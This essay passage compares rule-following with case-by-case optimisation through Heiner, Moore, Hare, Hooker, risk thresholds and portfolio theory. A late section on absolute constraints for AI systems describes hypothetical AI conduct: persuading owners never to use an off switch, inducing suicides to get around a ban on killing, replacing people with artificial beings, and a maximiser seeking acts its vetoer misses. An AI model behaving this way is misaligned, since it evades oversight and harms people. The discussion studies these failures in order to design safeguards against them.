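A maximiser could reply that the unreliable agent should keep the option of breaking promises but demand stronger evidence before using it. Suppose the apparent strength of the case for breaking a promise follows a bell curve, with the same spread for true exceptions and ordinary cases but a higher average for true exceptions. If the agent's current standard leads her to break 80% of the promises she should break (r = 0.8) and 10% of those she should keep (w = 0.1), the two averages are about 2.1 standard deviations apart. She does best with a stricter standard, under which she breaks 37% of the promises she should break and only 0.7% of those she should keep. Allowing her to break promises then gains an average of 0.12 per case instead of losing 0.55.

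This is a good reply if her strongest convictions are also her most accurate. It doesn't work if her errors are heavy-tailed, because the cases that look most compelling may be mostly mistakes. She also has to apply the stricter standard when she most wants to break the promise.

### When judgement improves

If the agent's judgement improves, she should be allowed more exceptions. If her w falls from 0.1 to 0.02, a constraint that used to raise her expected result by 0.55 per case would instead lower it by 0.21.

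Better evidence may not be enough, because the agent also has to use it well. Araki shows how the two combine. Suppose an adviser warns her of 90% of the true exceptions and gives a false alarm in 2% of ordinary cases. The adviser's ratio is 45, well above the limit of 19. But she acts on only 90% of the warnings, and she also breaks the promise in 5% of the cases without one. She therefore breaks it in 81.5% of true exceptions and 6.7% of ordinary cases, a ratio of about 12, so permission loses 0.23 per case. Even a perfect adviser would raise her ratio only to 18, still below the limit.

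The problem gets worse when information passes through several people, a case Araki adds to Heiner's theory. Suppose each person in a chain reports an exception 90% of the time when told of one, and 5% of the time when told there is none. The ratio of correct reports to false alarms, each measured as a rate, is 18 after one person, 8.8 after two and 5.8 after three. If 10% of cases are true exceptions and the stakes are equal, the ratio must exceed 9 for acting on reports to improve the expected result. Any one of these people could therefore be trusted to make exceptions when working alone, but an organisation that passes reports through two or three of them would do better with a constraint that rules exceptions out.

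According to Araki, practice makes people more reliable mainly with the kind of information they have practised on, and their reliability falls as they move away from it. Learning when to depart from a standard contract does not teach a lawyer when to depart from a safety procedure. An agent can gather evidence about her reliability while keeping to the constraint by recording each case in which she would have broken it and later checking, if the outcome reveals it, whether she would have been right.

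Heiner proved that, under certain conditions, an agent is most reliable overall when she uses information complex enough that she sometimes misreads it. Simpler information is easier to read but reveals less about the situation. Rules that limit her to decisions she always gets right are therefore too strict.

### When conditions become less predictable

Heiner expected people to rely more on rules as their environment became more uncertain. In a 1991 working paper, Langlois and Miceli point out that people also follow rules when little changes, because the same action keeps working. Their model covers both situations.

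Suppose a shopkeeper can stock ice cream, soup or bread. Ice cream earns 3 on hot days and nothing on cold ones, soup earns 3 on cold days and nothing on hot ones, and bread earns 2 on any day. She can follow a forecast that is sometimes wrong or stock the same thing every day.

| Hot days | Forecast correct | Always ice cream | Follow the forecast | Always bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 2.85 | 2.7 | 2 |
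| 70% | 80% | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

She should follow a rule in the first and last rows, but which rule depends on the climate. If the climate is stable, she should take the action that suits the usual conditions, and if it is very unpredictable, she should take one that does fairly well in any conditions.

Unpredictable weather alone doesn't favour a rule. If the forecast were still correct 80% of the time when half the days were hot, following it would earn 2.4 and beat both rules. Heiner's conclusion depends on his assumption that people's judgement worsens as conditions become more volatile. Langlois and Miceli show that even under that assumption, the agent may switch between rules and judgement more than once as volatility rises, depending on how quickly her judgement worsens.

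### Moore's argument against making exceptions

Moore made a philosophical argument of the same form eighty years earlier, in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was a consequentialist who counted other things besides pleasure as good, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* calls "ideal" consequentialism. He accepted that breaking a generally useful rule would sometimes have the best results. But he argued in the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* that people can never know which cases those are, and so ought never to break such a rule.

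His reason is that the rule is more likely to be right in any given case than a person who thinks she has found an exception. When the gain and the loss are equal, this comparison gives the same answer as Heiner's condition. In the promise example, always keeping the promise is right in 950 cases out of 1,000. The agent with w = 0.1 is right in 895 (40 true exceptions and 855 promises correctly kept), so she should follow the rule. The agent with w = 0.02 is right in 971, so she should judge each case herself.

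Moore's "never" therefore depends on the further claim that nobody's judgement is as accurate as a good rule. He also counts mistakes without considering their size. If a true exception gains 100 points and a false one still loses 10, the agent who is right in 895 cases gains 3,050 points over 1,000 cases by using her judgement. Moore might answer that people are as uncertain about the value of effects as about the effects themselves, so they shouldn't trust an estimate of 100 points.

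He also thought that people usually consider breaking a rule only when they want something they could get by breaking it, which biases their judgement. In Heiner's terms, temptation raises w. An agent whose w is 0.02 when she is calm and 0.1 when she is tempted should break promises only when calm, if she can tell which state she is in.

Moore also argues that breaking a rule can lead to further harm even when someone has correctly identified an exception. Other people will notice how her act resembles ordinary wrongdoing, not the circumstances that justified it, and she will find it easier to approve of such acts in future. In the example with w = 0.02, the agent breaks 59 promises in 1,000 cases and gains 210 points, so the gain disappears if each broken promise leads to further harm worth more than about 3.6 points. Moore even thought it right to punish someone who had been right to break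 a rule, because leniency would encourage others to break it wrongly.

Moore limited the argument to rules that are both generally useful and generally practised. For example, he thought it very doubtful that one person would do any good by abstaining from certain kinds of theft where they are common. And if people generally follow a bad rule, someone who breaks it to follow a better one sets a useful example. He still saw a strong probability in favour of following the custom, but he would not say that it always outweighs the individual's judgement.

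### Separating the choice of rules from the choice of acts

Other consequentialists had combined rules with calculation. John Austin thought people should judge rules by their utility and then, in most cases, judge acts by the rules. Mill called the familiar moral rules secondary principles and compared them to a nautical almanac, which sailors take to sea already calculated. He thought people need to appeal directly to utility only when secondary principles conflict.

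R. M. Hare developed this division in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At what he called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they have learned to feel strongly about. At the critical level, they examine the consequences in detail to select those principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who would need only critical thinking. In Heiner's formula, the archangel has r = 1 and w = 0, so permission never does harm. Hare put a person incapable of critical thinking at the other extreme, and he thought that real people fall somewhere in between.

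People still have to know when to set the principles aside, as they do with a rule of thumb. Switching levels is an action they can take at the right or wrong time, so Heiner's condition applies to it too.

Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan argued in 1986 for a restrictive consequentialism, in which agents keep good consequences as the standard but limit how much they calculate, because calculating can itself reduce the good they achieve. Pettit now explains this partly by pointing to consequences that depend on the attitude behind an act. For example, someone who helps you because she cares about you as a friend gives you her friendship as well as her help. If she would abandon you as soon as she calculated that helping somebody else would do more good, you would get the help without the friendship.

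That gives even a perfectly accurate agent a reason to restrict herself. With w = 0, Heiner's condition always permits the action, because it includes only the gains and losses from taking it. It omits what she gains from being someone who would not consider the action.

Langlois and Miceli describe another benefit of this kind. If other people can't predict what an agent will do, they may have to settle for a safe plan that earns 2, like the shopkeeper's bread. If the agent keeps only one option, they can choose the plan that fits it and earn 3. Courts that follow precedent help people in this way by letting them predict the legal consequences of their actions.

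### Rules as approximations

In *Deontology and virtue ethics as “effective theories” of consequentialist ethics*, Kulveit (2022) compares moral rules to the simplified theories that physicists use when an exact calculation is too hard. Someone using a pocket calculator to aim a gun should use Newton's mechanics, even though quantum mechanics is the deeper theory, because a calculation from the quantum level would fail. Kulveit argues that consequentialism itself similarly implies that people with limited knowledge and computing power should not try to calculate the consequences of every act.

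Kulveit thinks direct calculation works well when there are few options with fairly predictable results, as when a paramedic chooses between several casualties with different chances of survival. It works badly when there are very many options, because people then compare only a few of them and don't look far enough ahead. If a clever argument supports breaking a sensible rule such as "Do not lie", he takes that as a sign that the argument is probably wrong. He writes that after rapid advances in machine learning, people proposed extreme actions such as sabotaging other people's work, but these proposals looked bad once people considered how others would respond and the effect on cooperation.

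Kulveit also treats a person's future self as someone she delegates most of her decisions to. Pettit's example of this is a scholar who is asked to review an important book. It would be best to accept and write the review, but she has often failed to deliver, so she may do better to decline. Suppose a finished review is worth 10 and an unfinished one −10. If she has a 40% chance of finishing, accepting has an expected value of −2. Kulveit would advise her to work on becoming more reliable, since an act's effects on the agent's own character are often larger than its other effects.

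One reader objected that a real utilitarian has a fair chance of someday having to do something that seriously conflicts with conventional morality. This may be true, but by Heiner's reasoning she would also have to recognise such a situation when it arose. Kulveit warns that confused calculations don't feel confused to the person making them. He says he was most prone to them when consequentialism seemed clearly the only sensible theory. But he doesn't think rules or virtues solve the problem, since they also have serious limits.

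### Whether the errors return in the choice of rules

A consequentialist still has to estimate the consequences of rules to choose which ones to follow. An agent who misjudges acts might misjudge a rule just as badly, and would then repeat the mistake in every case the rule covers.

Kulveit answers that the results of people applying a rule many times are easier to estimate and check than the result of a single case. Suppose every lie of a certain kind does 1 point more harm than telling the truth, and an agent estimates this difference with errors that have a standard deviation of 10. If she judges each lie separately, she will wrongly favour lying 46% of the time. If she averages her estimates over 400 such lies, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and she has a 2.3% chance of choosing the wrong rule.

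Averaging does not reduce errors that the cases share. Suppose she also overestimates the value of every lie by 2 points. The table shows her expected loss per case.

| | Judging each lie | Choosing one rule from 400 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No shared bias | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Bias of 2 points in favour of lying | 0.54 | 0.98 |

With the bias, choosing a rule makes things worse. When she judges case by case, her random errors sometimes cancel the bias, and she tells the truth. If she instead averages across cases to choose a rule, she will almost certainly adopt one that permits lying.

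Choosing among rules instead of acts makes the optimizer's curse milder by leaving fewer options to compare, but only if the agent considers just a few simple rules. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation can combine in 1,024 ways, and a rule could permit or forbid the act in each, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. If she searches these for the rule with the highest estimated value, she will probably find one whose exceptions fit the errors in her estimates.

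People can also check a rule against experience, but only if some people follow it and others don't. When nearly everyone follows it, there is little evidence of what happens without it. Experience is also not much help with rules against very rare disasters.

Rules also help because people can choose them before they are tempted. Someone who decides at breakfast never to drive after drinking will probably judge the risk better than she would at midnight. But choosing early removes only the biases that temptation causes. Even when calm, council members who care too little about people who can't vote will write rules that neglect them.

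The same problem affects Heiner's condition, because the agent has to estimate r and w for herself. If she is overconfident, she will permit too many exceptions. She can guard against this by comparing how much she would lose from each possible mistake. In the promise example, she loses 0.21 per case by forbidding exceptions if w is 0.02, and 0.55 per case by permitting them if w is 0.1. If she isn't sure which value is correct, she should permit exceptions only if she is more than 72% confident that w is 0.02.

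Some rules may not depend on anyone's estimates. Langlois suggests that agents who allow themselves too many actions tend to do worse, and then lose resources or copy their more successful rivals. Useful constraints could spread this way even if nobody understood why they worked. Langlois adds that the usual cautions about such arguments apply, including that selection favours rules that help the people who follow them, even if those rules harm everyone else.

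Selection and experience both fit rules to past conditions, so neither helps much in a new situation. Suppose circumstances change and breaking the promise becomes right in 40% of cases instead of 5%. If the agent's judgement is as good as before, with r = 0.8 and w = 0.1, the old constraint now lowers her expected result by 2.6 points per case. But her judgement also comes from past cases, and may be much worse in the new ones. If r falls to 0.6 and w rises to 0.5, allowing her to break the promise lowers her expected result by 0.6 points per case, so she should keep the rule even though its exceptions are eight times as common.

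## What rules require and where they fail

A constraint means the agent doesn't have to value the options it rules out, but she still has to recognise them. If a rule forbids lying, she doesn't need to estimate what a lie would achieve, but she does need to know whether what she plans to say is a lie.

Recognising a lie is usually easier than estimating its value, because whether a statement is false depends on fewer facts than its consequences do. But she can still misjudge whether a statement is a lie, and these mistakes matter more when she searches thoroughly. Suppose a check catches 99% of forbidden options, its misses are independent, and every forbidden option has a higher estimated value than any permitted one. A maximiser then takes a forbidden option whenever the check misses at least one.

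| Forbidden options she considers | Chance that she takes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

The same check works well for someone who thinks of one or two forbidden options and hardly restrains an agent that considers 1,000. (If the misses share a cause, the chance of at least one is lower.)

### Keeping a rule when breaking it is better

Suppose a lie would certainly do more good than the truth. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and restricted utilitarianism*, argued that moral rules are only rules of thumb and can't by themselves make an act right. On this view, someone who refuses to tell the lie is guilty of rule worship, because she follows the rule against lying where it no longer does any good.

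An agent who uses the rule only as a decision procedure can appeal to Heiner's condition and reply that she isn't reliable enough to pick out such cases. A rule consequentialist needs a further reply, because she thinks the rule also determines what is right, even when nobody doubts the facts.

She could amend the rule to "Do not lie, except in cases like this". Complying with the amended rule has better results than complying with the original. But an exception would also improve the results in every other case where breaking a rule would do more good, so she would have to keep adding exceptions until her rules required exactly the same acts as act consequentialism. This is known as the collapse objection, which the philosopher David Lyons developed in 1965.

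According to Hooker's *Rule Consequentialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory compares codes by the results of people accepting them. These results include the loss of trust if everyone is ready to add exceptions, and the effort of teaching the code. Suppose a simple code is worth *n* once people accept it, minus 1 for teaching it, and a more complicated code is worth *n* + 5, minus 7 for teaching it. The simple code has the higher net value, *n* − 1 compared with *n* − 2, although people would do more good by complying with the complicated one.

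This answer works for people, who learn slowly and watch what others do. If the burden of teaching the complicated code were only 5, that code would win by *n* to *n* − 1. For an agent that can easily memorise a million exceptions, the argument for a short code has to rest on trust and on the danger of adding mistaken exceptions.

Hooker answers the charge of rule worship with an overriding rule to prevent disasters. This rule doesn't apply when breaking another rule would produce only a slightly better result, so the theory doesn't collapse into act consequentialism. But he concedes that what counts as a disaster may depend on which rule the agent would have to break. A loss large enough to justify a lie might not justify injuring an innocent person. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* examines whether the rule is too vague and whether that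 matters.

The agent also has to estimate how much is at stake. If she occasionally makes very large errors, many of the outcomes she acts to prevent may seem disastrous only because her value model is wrong.

Critics also find it incoherent to choose rules for their good results and then forbid the act with the best results. Hooker replies that rule consequentialists need not aim to maximise the good. They can aim to act in impartially defensible ways, and believe that his theory gives the best account of which rules are impartially defensible. He admits that this defence is weaker if the argument for the theory starts from a commitment to good consequences, as it does for anyone who adopts rules because they improve her expected results. She can avoid the incoherence by treating the rules as a decision procedure and accepting that she will sometimes act wrongly by following them. Hooker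 (2026) returns to collapse, rule worship and incoherence in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*.

### How much risk a rule allows

Almost any act has some chance of breaking a rule. Driving to the shops might kill someone. If a rule against killing forbids every act that might kill, nobody may drive or do much else. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, you may point a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at someone and pull the trigger. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) traces versions of this dilemma to several earlier philosophers, including Frank Jackson and Michael Smith.

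Jackson and Smith argued in 2006 that the obvious solution, setting a limit on the chance of breaking the rule, leads to contradictory verdicts. Suppose you may kill in self-defence only if your attacker is to blame for the attack, and you may act if the chance of error is below 1%. Two people attack you, and each has a 0.8% chance of being innocent, perhaps because someone drugged them. Considered separately, each shooting is allowed. But the chance that at least one attacker is innocent is 1 − 0.992² = 1.6%, so you may not shoot both. After 100 such shootings, each within the limit, the chance that you have killed at least one innocent person is 55%.

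Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, suggests allowing less risk to an agent who has already taken some. With a total risk budget of 1%, you may shoot the first attacker but not the second. However, everyday activities can also use up a budget. If a driver may take a total risk of 1 in 10,000 of killing someone, and each trip carries a risk of 1 in a million, she has to stop driving after 100 trips. Renewing her budget every year would let her resume driving, but her lifetime risk could again grow well beyond the limit.

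Whether a probability threshold permits an act can also depend on how finely the agent divides up the possible outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders who want to test identical missiles and ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray. If the first commander's missile did so, it would kill 100 civilians, so he is not allowed to test it. The second commander's would hit one of two buildings, killing either 99 or 101 civilians, with a 0.2% chance of each. She ignores both outcomes and goes ahead, although her test is as likely as his to kill civilians and would kill the same number on average.

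Barrington's remedy is to limit an act's expected violations, which are the sum of each possible violation's severity times its probability. In his example, killing one person scores −10 million and the limit is −1,000, so the agent rules out any act with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, then picks the remaining option with the highest expected value. The limit for killing two people is 1 in 20,000 (Barrington's text has 1 in 5,000, which doesn't follow from his formula). If a car has a 1 in a million chance of killing one person, driving it scores −10 and is allowed. If a crash would instead set off a nuclear war that killed 8 billion people, the same chance scores −80 billion, so driving is ruled out.

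This treats both commanders alike, but the agent must again estimate probabilities and severities, at least for violations. If she underestimates the risk of an act by a factor of 100, she may allow it.

Any such limit can also make information harmful. In another of Barrington's cases, Ronnie may not kill, but may take a 1% risk of killing. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is chamber 1, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it causes many other deaths. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and nobody dies either way.

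Suppose the number of other deaths is 1,000. If Ronnie doesn't know which chamber is loaded, he may pull the trigger, and the expected number of deaths is 0.01. If he looks first, he never pulls it, because the rule forbids him to when chamber 1 is loaded and he has no reason to otherwise. The expected number then rises to 10. Barrington thinks that someone who accepts absolute duties should accept this pattern. A consequentialist who adopts the limit only for its good results has to count it as a disadvantage.

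### Rules about kinds of act

Tenenbaum thinks the mistake is to make a rule's force depend on a probability multiplied by a value. He argues that moral rules apply to kinds of act. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, and each can have its own rule. You might be allowed to endanger people only for something very important, but be allowed to impose trivial risks on them for small benefits.

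In the case of the two attackers, the rule could be that you may kill only someone you know is to blame. You would apply this to each attacker separately, without adding up percentages. You may shoot both if you know both are to blame, but you may not shoot either one without knowing this about them.

The problem returns in a milder form over a long war. A soldier might know that each person he shoots at is an enemy fighter, and also know that he will eventually make a mistake. Tenenbaum answers that a series of acts can be an act of a different kind, with different rules. In his example, someone takes a dog to an office where one colleague has a severe allergy. The dog is dangerous only if the colleague gets stuck in a lift with it. An occasional trip in the lift is permissible because the risk is tiny. But if the dog's owner becomes the lift operator and brings it every day, an accident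 becomes likely, and the series is impermissible even though the risk of each trip is unchanged.

Tenenbaum doesn't consider this a contradiction. A careful cyclist might reasonably ride to a concert once but decide that riding the same route to work for ten years is too dangerous.

The agent still needs to know which series to judge as a whole. A system of criminal courts will almost certainly punish some innocent people, but Tenenbaum thinks it can be permissible. He also imagines a virus that would escape if you drove to buy running shoes and would almost certainly kill one person. Each individual's risk is only about 1 in 7 billion, but he thinks driving would be impermissible. He argues that running a justice system is a different kind of act from holding a single trial, whereas spreading the virus's risk over billions of people changes nothing important. This seems right about both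 cases, but it doesn't provide a test for new ones.

Rules about kinds of act can also permit the more dangerous of two acts. Tenenbaum says he shoots so badly that giving someone a lift might be more likely to kill them than firing at them from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering them. A consequentialist would normally prefer the less deadly act, but she might still adopt the rule if people estimate such risks poorly and can easily recognise a gun.

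### Keeping the rule and causing the same harm

When a constraint rules out an option, a maximiser picks the best-looking one that remains, which may do the same harm. Barrington warns that an AI system forbidden to kill people might instead make them so miserable that they kill themselves.

A more ordinary example is the boss who asks whether you left work early. You valued a lie at −1, because you thought it had a 5% chance of being discovered and that discovery would be worth −20. If the real chance is 20%, the lie is worth −4, which is worse than the truth at −2. A constraint against lying should now help you, because it removes an option you overvalue.

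But you could also say, truthfully, "I stayed until I'd finished the report", and let your boss assume you finished late in the evening. If a misleading answer is as likely to be discovered as a lie and would make her just as angry, you will also estimate it at −1. It breaks no rule, so you choose it and end up with −4.

| Option | Your estimate | True value | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | −1 | −4 | No |
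| Misleading answer | −1 | −4 | Yes |
| Tell the truth | −2 | −2 | Yes |
| Say nothing | −3 | −3 | Yes |

You lose 2 points compared with telling the truth, as you would have without the rule. The rule removed one option, but your value model was wrong about every option that involved deceiving your boss.

This is why a constrained maximiser still needs accurate values for the options that remain. If all her estimates for permitted options are within e of the truth, her choice is worth at most 2e less than the best permitted option. A constraint improves this guarantee only if it removes the options with the largest errors. In the table, the largest error is 3 points both before and after the constraint. A rule against all deception would remove both overvalued options and leave only exact estimates, so you would tell the truth.

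A broader rule is harder to evade but requires more judgement. You can check whether a sentence is false by comparing it with the facts, but to check whether it is deceptive, you have to predict what your boss will conclude from it. A rule against causing harm would cover every substitute, but to apply it you would have to predict all the consequences, which the constraint was meant to spare you from doing. Broad rules also forbid more harmless options, such as keeping quiet about a surprise party.

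Barrington accepts that designers have to specify prohibitions well enough to prevent such substitutions. His model adds some protection, because the reasons behind a rule also count in the value model. An agent that may not kill also treats death as bad when it compares permitted options, so it has a reason to avoid driving people to suicide. This protection depends on the agent predicting the suicides and giving them enough weight, so it doesn't help if the constraint was meant to guard against mistakes about either.

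Searching less thoroughly can help too. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-rated fraction q of the actions a person might take, so it is at most 1/q times as likely as the person to take any given action. Combined with a constraint, it offers some protection against loopholes that nobody thought of, provided people rarely use them.

### When every option breaks a rule

Two rules can conflict. Kant held that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. If another rule forbids you to help murderers, and staying silent would give your friend away, then every option breaks a rule. A procedure that removes forbidden options would leave nothing to choose from. Barrington acknowledges that agents need a separate procedure for such cases, or an explanation of why they can't arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ben Eggleston's objection that rule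 consequentialism has no plausible way to handle conflicts between rules.

One solution is to weigh the rules against each other. In Barrington's example, a lie scores −100 and helping the murderer scores −100,000. Lying is then justified if it lowers the chance of your friend's murder by more than 1 in 1,000. Each rule is still a constraint that no ordinary benefit can override, but it acts as a penalty when weighed against other rules, so the choice can depend on how accurate the weights are.

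Barrington later proposed rounding, which also gives an answer when every option is too risky. The agent rounds each option's expected violations to the nearest multiple of some number and chooses the option with the lowest result, breaking ties by expected value. Suppose a killing counts as 1 and she rounds to the nearest 0.02. Risks of 6.0% and 6.1% both become 0.06, so she can choose the slightly riskier option if it would do much more good. If she always had to take the smallest risk, she would give up that good to avoid a tenth of a percentage point of risk. But rounding also creates cutoffs. A risk of 6.9% becomes 0.06 and one of 7.1% becomes 0.08, so no benefit could justify choosing the second over the first.

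Designers could avoid many conflicts by writing only prohibitions and keeping one option, such as doing nothing, that never breaks the prohibitions. But doing nothing can be disastrous when an agent is driving a car or controlling a power grid.

### Cases the rule did not anticipate

A rule can also be unclear about cases its writers didn't foresee. Shortening someone's life by a few seconds isn't normally killing them, while shortening it by decades may be. Barrington suggests measuring violations by degree. If a death that shortens a life by 50 years scores −10 million, an act that shortens it by one year might score −200,000. With the limit at −1,000, the agent could take up to a 1 in 200 chance of shortening someone's life by a year. This avoids a sharp line between killing and not killing, but it requires a number for each degree of harm, and those numbers can be wrong in unfamiliar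 cases.

Rules can be hard to apply even when their meaning is clear. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) examines how much computation an agent needs to solve problems posed by consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Stenseke finds that most of the problems are intractable under all three approaches, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

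He illustrates intractability with a salad bar. Rating 30 ingredients separately takes 30 steps. But ingredients that are good on their own can taste terrible together, so finding the best salad may require tasting every combination. There are 2³⁰ − 1 combinations (about 1.07 billion), and tasting one per second would take 34 years.

A rule can create the same difficulty. An agent can check 30 acts one at a time against a rule that forbids poisoning people. But if she sells chemicals that are harmless alone but poisonous together, she might have to check every combination. This is harder than adding up separate risks, which takes only one pass through the list.

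These are worst-case results about finding perfect solutions, so they don't show that rules and predictions are equally hard to use in ordinary cases. Stenseke emphasises the trade-off between the best answer and one that is good enough for the time available. An agent can quickly check one proposed act against "Do not lie", but a longer code with general rules and interacting exceptions may be harder to check.

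### Absolute constraints for AI systems

Barrington argues that developers should train AI systems with constraints that no amount of value can override. His main argument is that a system's choice to do something catastrophic is itself evidence that its goals are flawed. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that its designers, if fully informed, would want it to kill millions of people, and a one-in-1,000 chance that flawed goals would lead it to try. If it does try, the chance that it is right is only about 0.1%, so a prohibition would almost always improve the result.

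With these figures, the gain in the rare case where the system is right would have to be about 1,000 times the loss in the other cases to make up for it. A maximiser could object that the gain might be that large, but the estimate comes from the same system whose goals are probably flawed.

Barrington also considers a system that has good reasons to do something its designers would hate. Suppose the resources that keep 100 people happy could instead support a million artificial beings, each ten times happier. A system that maximises total happiness would replace the people, because doing so would produce 100,000 times as much happiness. Designers could try to prevent this by training the system to believe that people are more valuable than any number of such beings. But if that belief is false, the system may discard it when it finds contrary evidence. If the designers make the belief too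 strong to discard, it may lead to other false beliefs. For example, the system might conclude that human DNA is what matters and replace people with unconscious creatures that have it. A constraint can forbid the replacement without distorting the system's beliefs.

Barrington sees a similar advantage in getting a system to accept correction, including being switched off. Earlier proposals tried to make the system indifferent to whether anyone presses the off switch, which requires a balance that is very hard to achieve. A constraint would let the system prefer to keep running, but forbid it to interfere with the switch and require it to shut down when someone presses it. Barrington concedes that the system would still have a reason to look for loopholes. For example, it might persuade its owners never to use the switch.

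Constraints can also make learning safer. A system that learns by trial and error has to try acts that may turn out badly, and some are too dangerous to try even once. Forbidding those few gives up little value, because they are very unlikely to be the best acts available.

Barrington describes two ways to train such a system. One bases its reward on the risks it takes as well as on the results. If a painkiller has a 50% chance of killing a patient, the developers penalise the system for prescribing it even when the patient recovers. The other trains two parts separately, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks any with an unacceptable risk of breaking a rule. He points to limited success with a similar design in 2021, but his own argument includes no experiments.

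Some researchers expect advanced systems to abandon constraints, because an agent that doesn't maximise expected value will sometimes miss out on reward. Barrington replies that they are assuming the reward depends only on outcomes. If the developers also penalise unacceptable risks, the system gets more reward by respecting the constraints. In the two-part design, the maximiser learns that the vetoer will block certain acts and stops proposing them.

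The reply is convincing only for acts that the vetoer recognises, because the same training rewards the maximiser for finding harmful acts that the vetoer misses. A vetoer that catches 99% of forbidden acts offers little protection if the maximiser can search through thousands of them. Developers would have to test the vetoer on the acts that the maximiser proposes, since a sample of ordinary acts would contain few that the vetoer misjudges.

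A limit on the risk of each decision also fails to limit the total risk when a system makes many decisions. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and a widely used system makes a million decisions a day, each at half that limit. It would obey the limit every time and still kill about 50 people a day. To keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000 per day, its developers would have to limit each decision to an average risk of 1 in 10 billion. Nobody could rely on an estimate that small, because the chance of a mistake in the estimate would be far larger. Forbidding whole kinds of act avoids the need for such estimates, but only if the system can recognise those acts almost without fail.

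## Optimised choices compared with simple rules in practice

Researchers have compared optimised choices with simpler ones in investing, monetary policy and hiring, but the simple alternative differs from case to case. A ban on short sales is a constraint that removes some portfolios before the investor compares the rest. An investor who divides her money equally, or a central bank that sets interest rates by a short formula, ignores some or all of the available estimates. A hiring test replaces the manager's estimate of an applicant's quality with a computed one.

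### A small error and an extreme portfolio

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out the best portfolio for an investor who cares only about its expected return and variance. His method, mean-variance optimisation, needs an estimate of each asset's expected return and variance, and of how each pair of assets moves together. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method tends to maximise the effects of errors in these estimates, and can do worse than dividing the money equally among the assets. He still thought it used information more efficiently than many ad hoc techniques.

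DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme example. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The investor should put half her money in each. But suppose she estimates the first asset's return at 9%. For two equally risky assets with correlation ρ and estimated returns μ₁ and μ₂, the optimal weights are proportional to μ₁ − ρμ₂ and μ₂ − ρμ₁, which here are 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Dividing each by their sum, 0.17, gives weights of 635% and −535%. The negative weight means she sells the second asset short, borrowing and selling it to buy more of the first.

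| | Weights | Forecast return | True expected return | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 50%, 50% | 8.5% | 8% | 19.9% |
| Optimised | 635%, −535% | 14.4% | 8% | 25.9% |
| Optimised, no short sales | 100%, 0% | 9% | 8% | 20.0% |

The optimised portfolio is 30% riskier than equal division and has the same expected return, although the investor expects to earn 14.4%. An error of this size would not be unusual. The difference between the two assets' returns has a standard deviation of 2.8% a year, so its average over ten years of data would have a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

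Moving all her money from one asset to the other hardly changes the risk. Because value changes so little from one portfolio to the next, a small error in the estimated returns is enough to move her choice a very long way, so the flat maximum alone does not protect her. The ban on short sales stops the move after a short distance, while the loss from the mistake is still small.

### Fourteen methods against equal division

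*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), the published version of the paper, compares 14 portfolio methods with dividing money equally among the assets, using seven sets of monthly returns. Some methods use the raw estimates, and others shrink them, ignore expected returns or ban short sales. In the main tests described in the draft, DeMiguel and colleagues used the previous 120 months of returns to estimate each method's inputs, chose a portfolio, recorded its return the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated. Past prices show what any portfolio would have earned, so the researchers didn't need a model to evaluate choices nobody had made, whereas studies of refugee matching often need one.

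None of the 14 methods was consistently better than equal division on Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or turnover. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation. The certainty-equivalent return is the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. Turnover is how much the investor has to trade.

For a set of portfolios based on sectors of the S&P 500, DeMiguel and colleagues found that a portfolio optimised with hindsight from the whole period had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, compared with 0.19 for equal division. Without hindsight, estimation error more than offset the gain from better diversification.

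DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic method would need before it could be expected to beat equal division. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need around 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors typically use five or ten years. Most of the method's poor performance comes from errors in estimating expected returns. If an asset's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%, ten years of data give its average return a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, and 250 years of data still give one of 1.3 points.

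More assets also require more estimates. An investor needs 350 means, variances and covariances for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) starts from the problem that these additional estimates make results on new data worse, although in theory a larger choice of assets can only help. One would expect this if a longer list of options requires a more accurate value model.

More surprisingly, shrinkage did not solve the problem. DeMiguel and colleagues found that methods that allowed for estimation error but permitted short sales did much worse than both equal division and methods that banned short sales. The two-asset example suggests why. If shrinkage halved the error, the investor would estimate the first asset's return at 8.5% and still choose weights of 352% and −252%. Even when a correction makes every estimate more accurate, the remaining error can be enough for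 an optimiser to produce an extreme portfolio.

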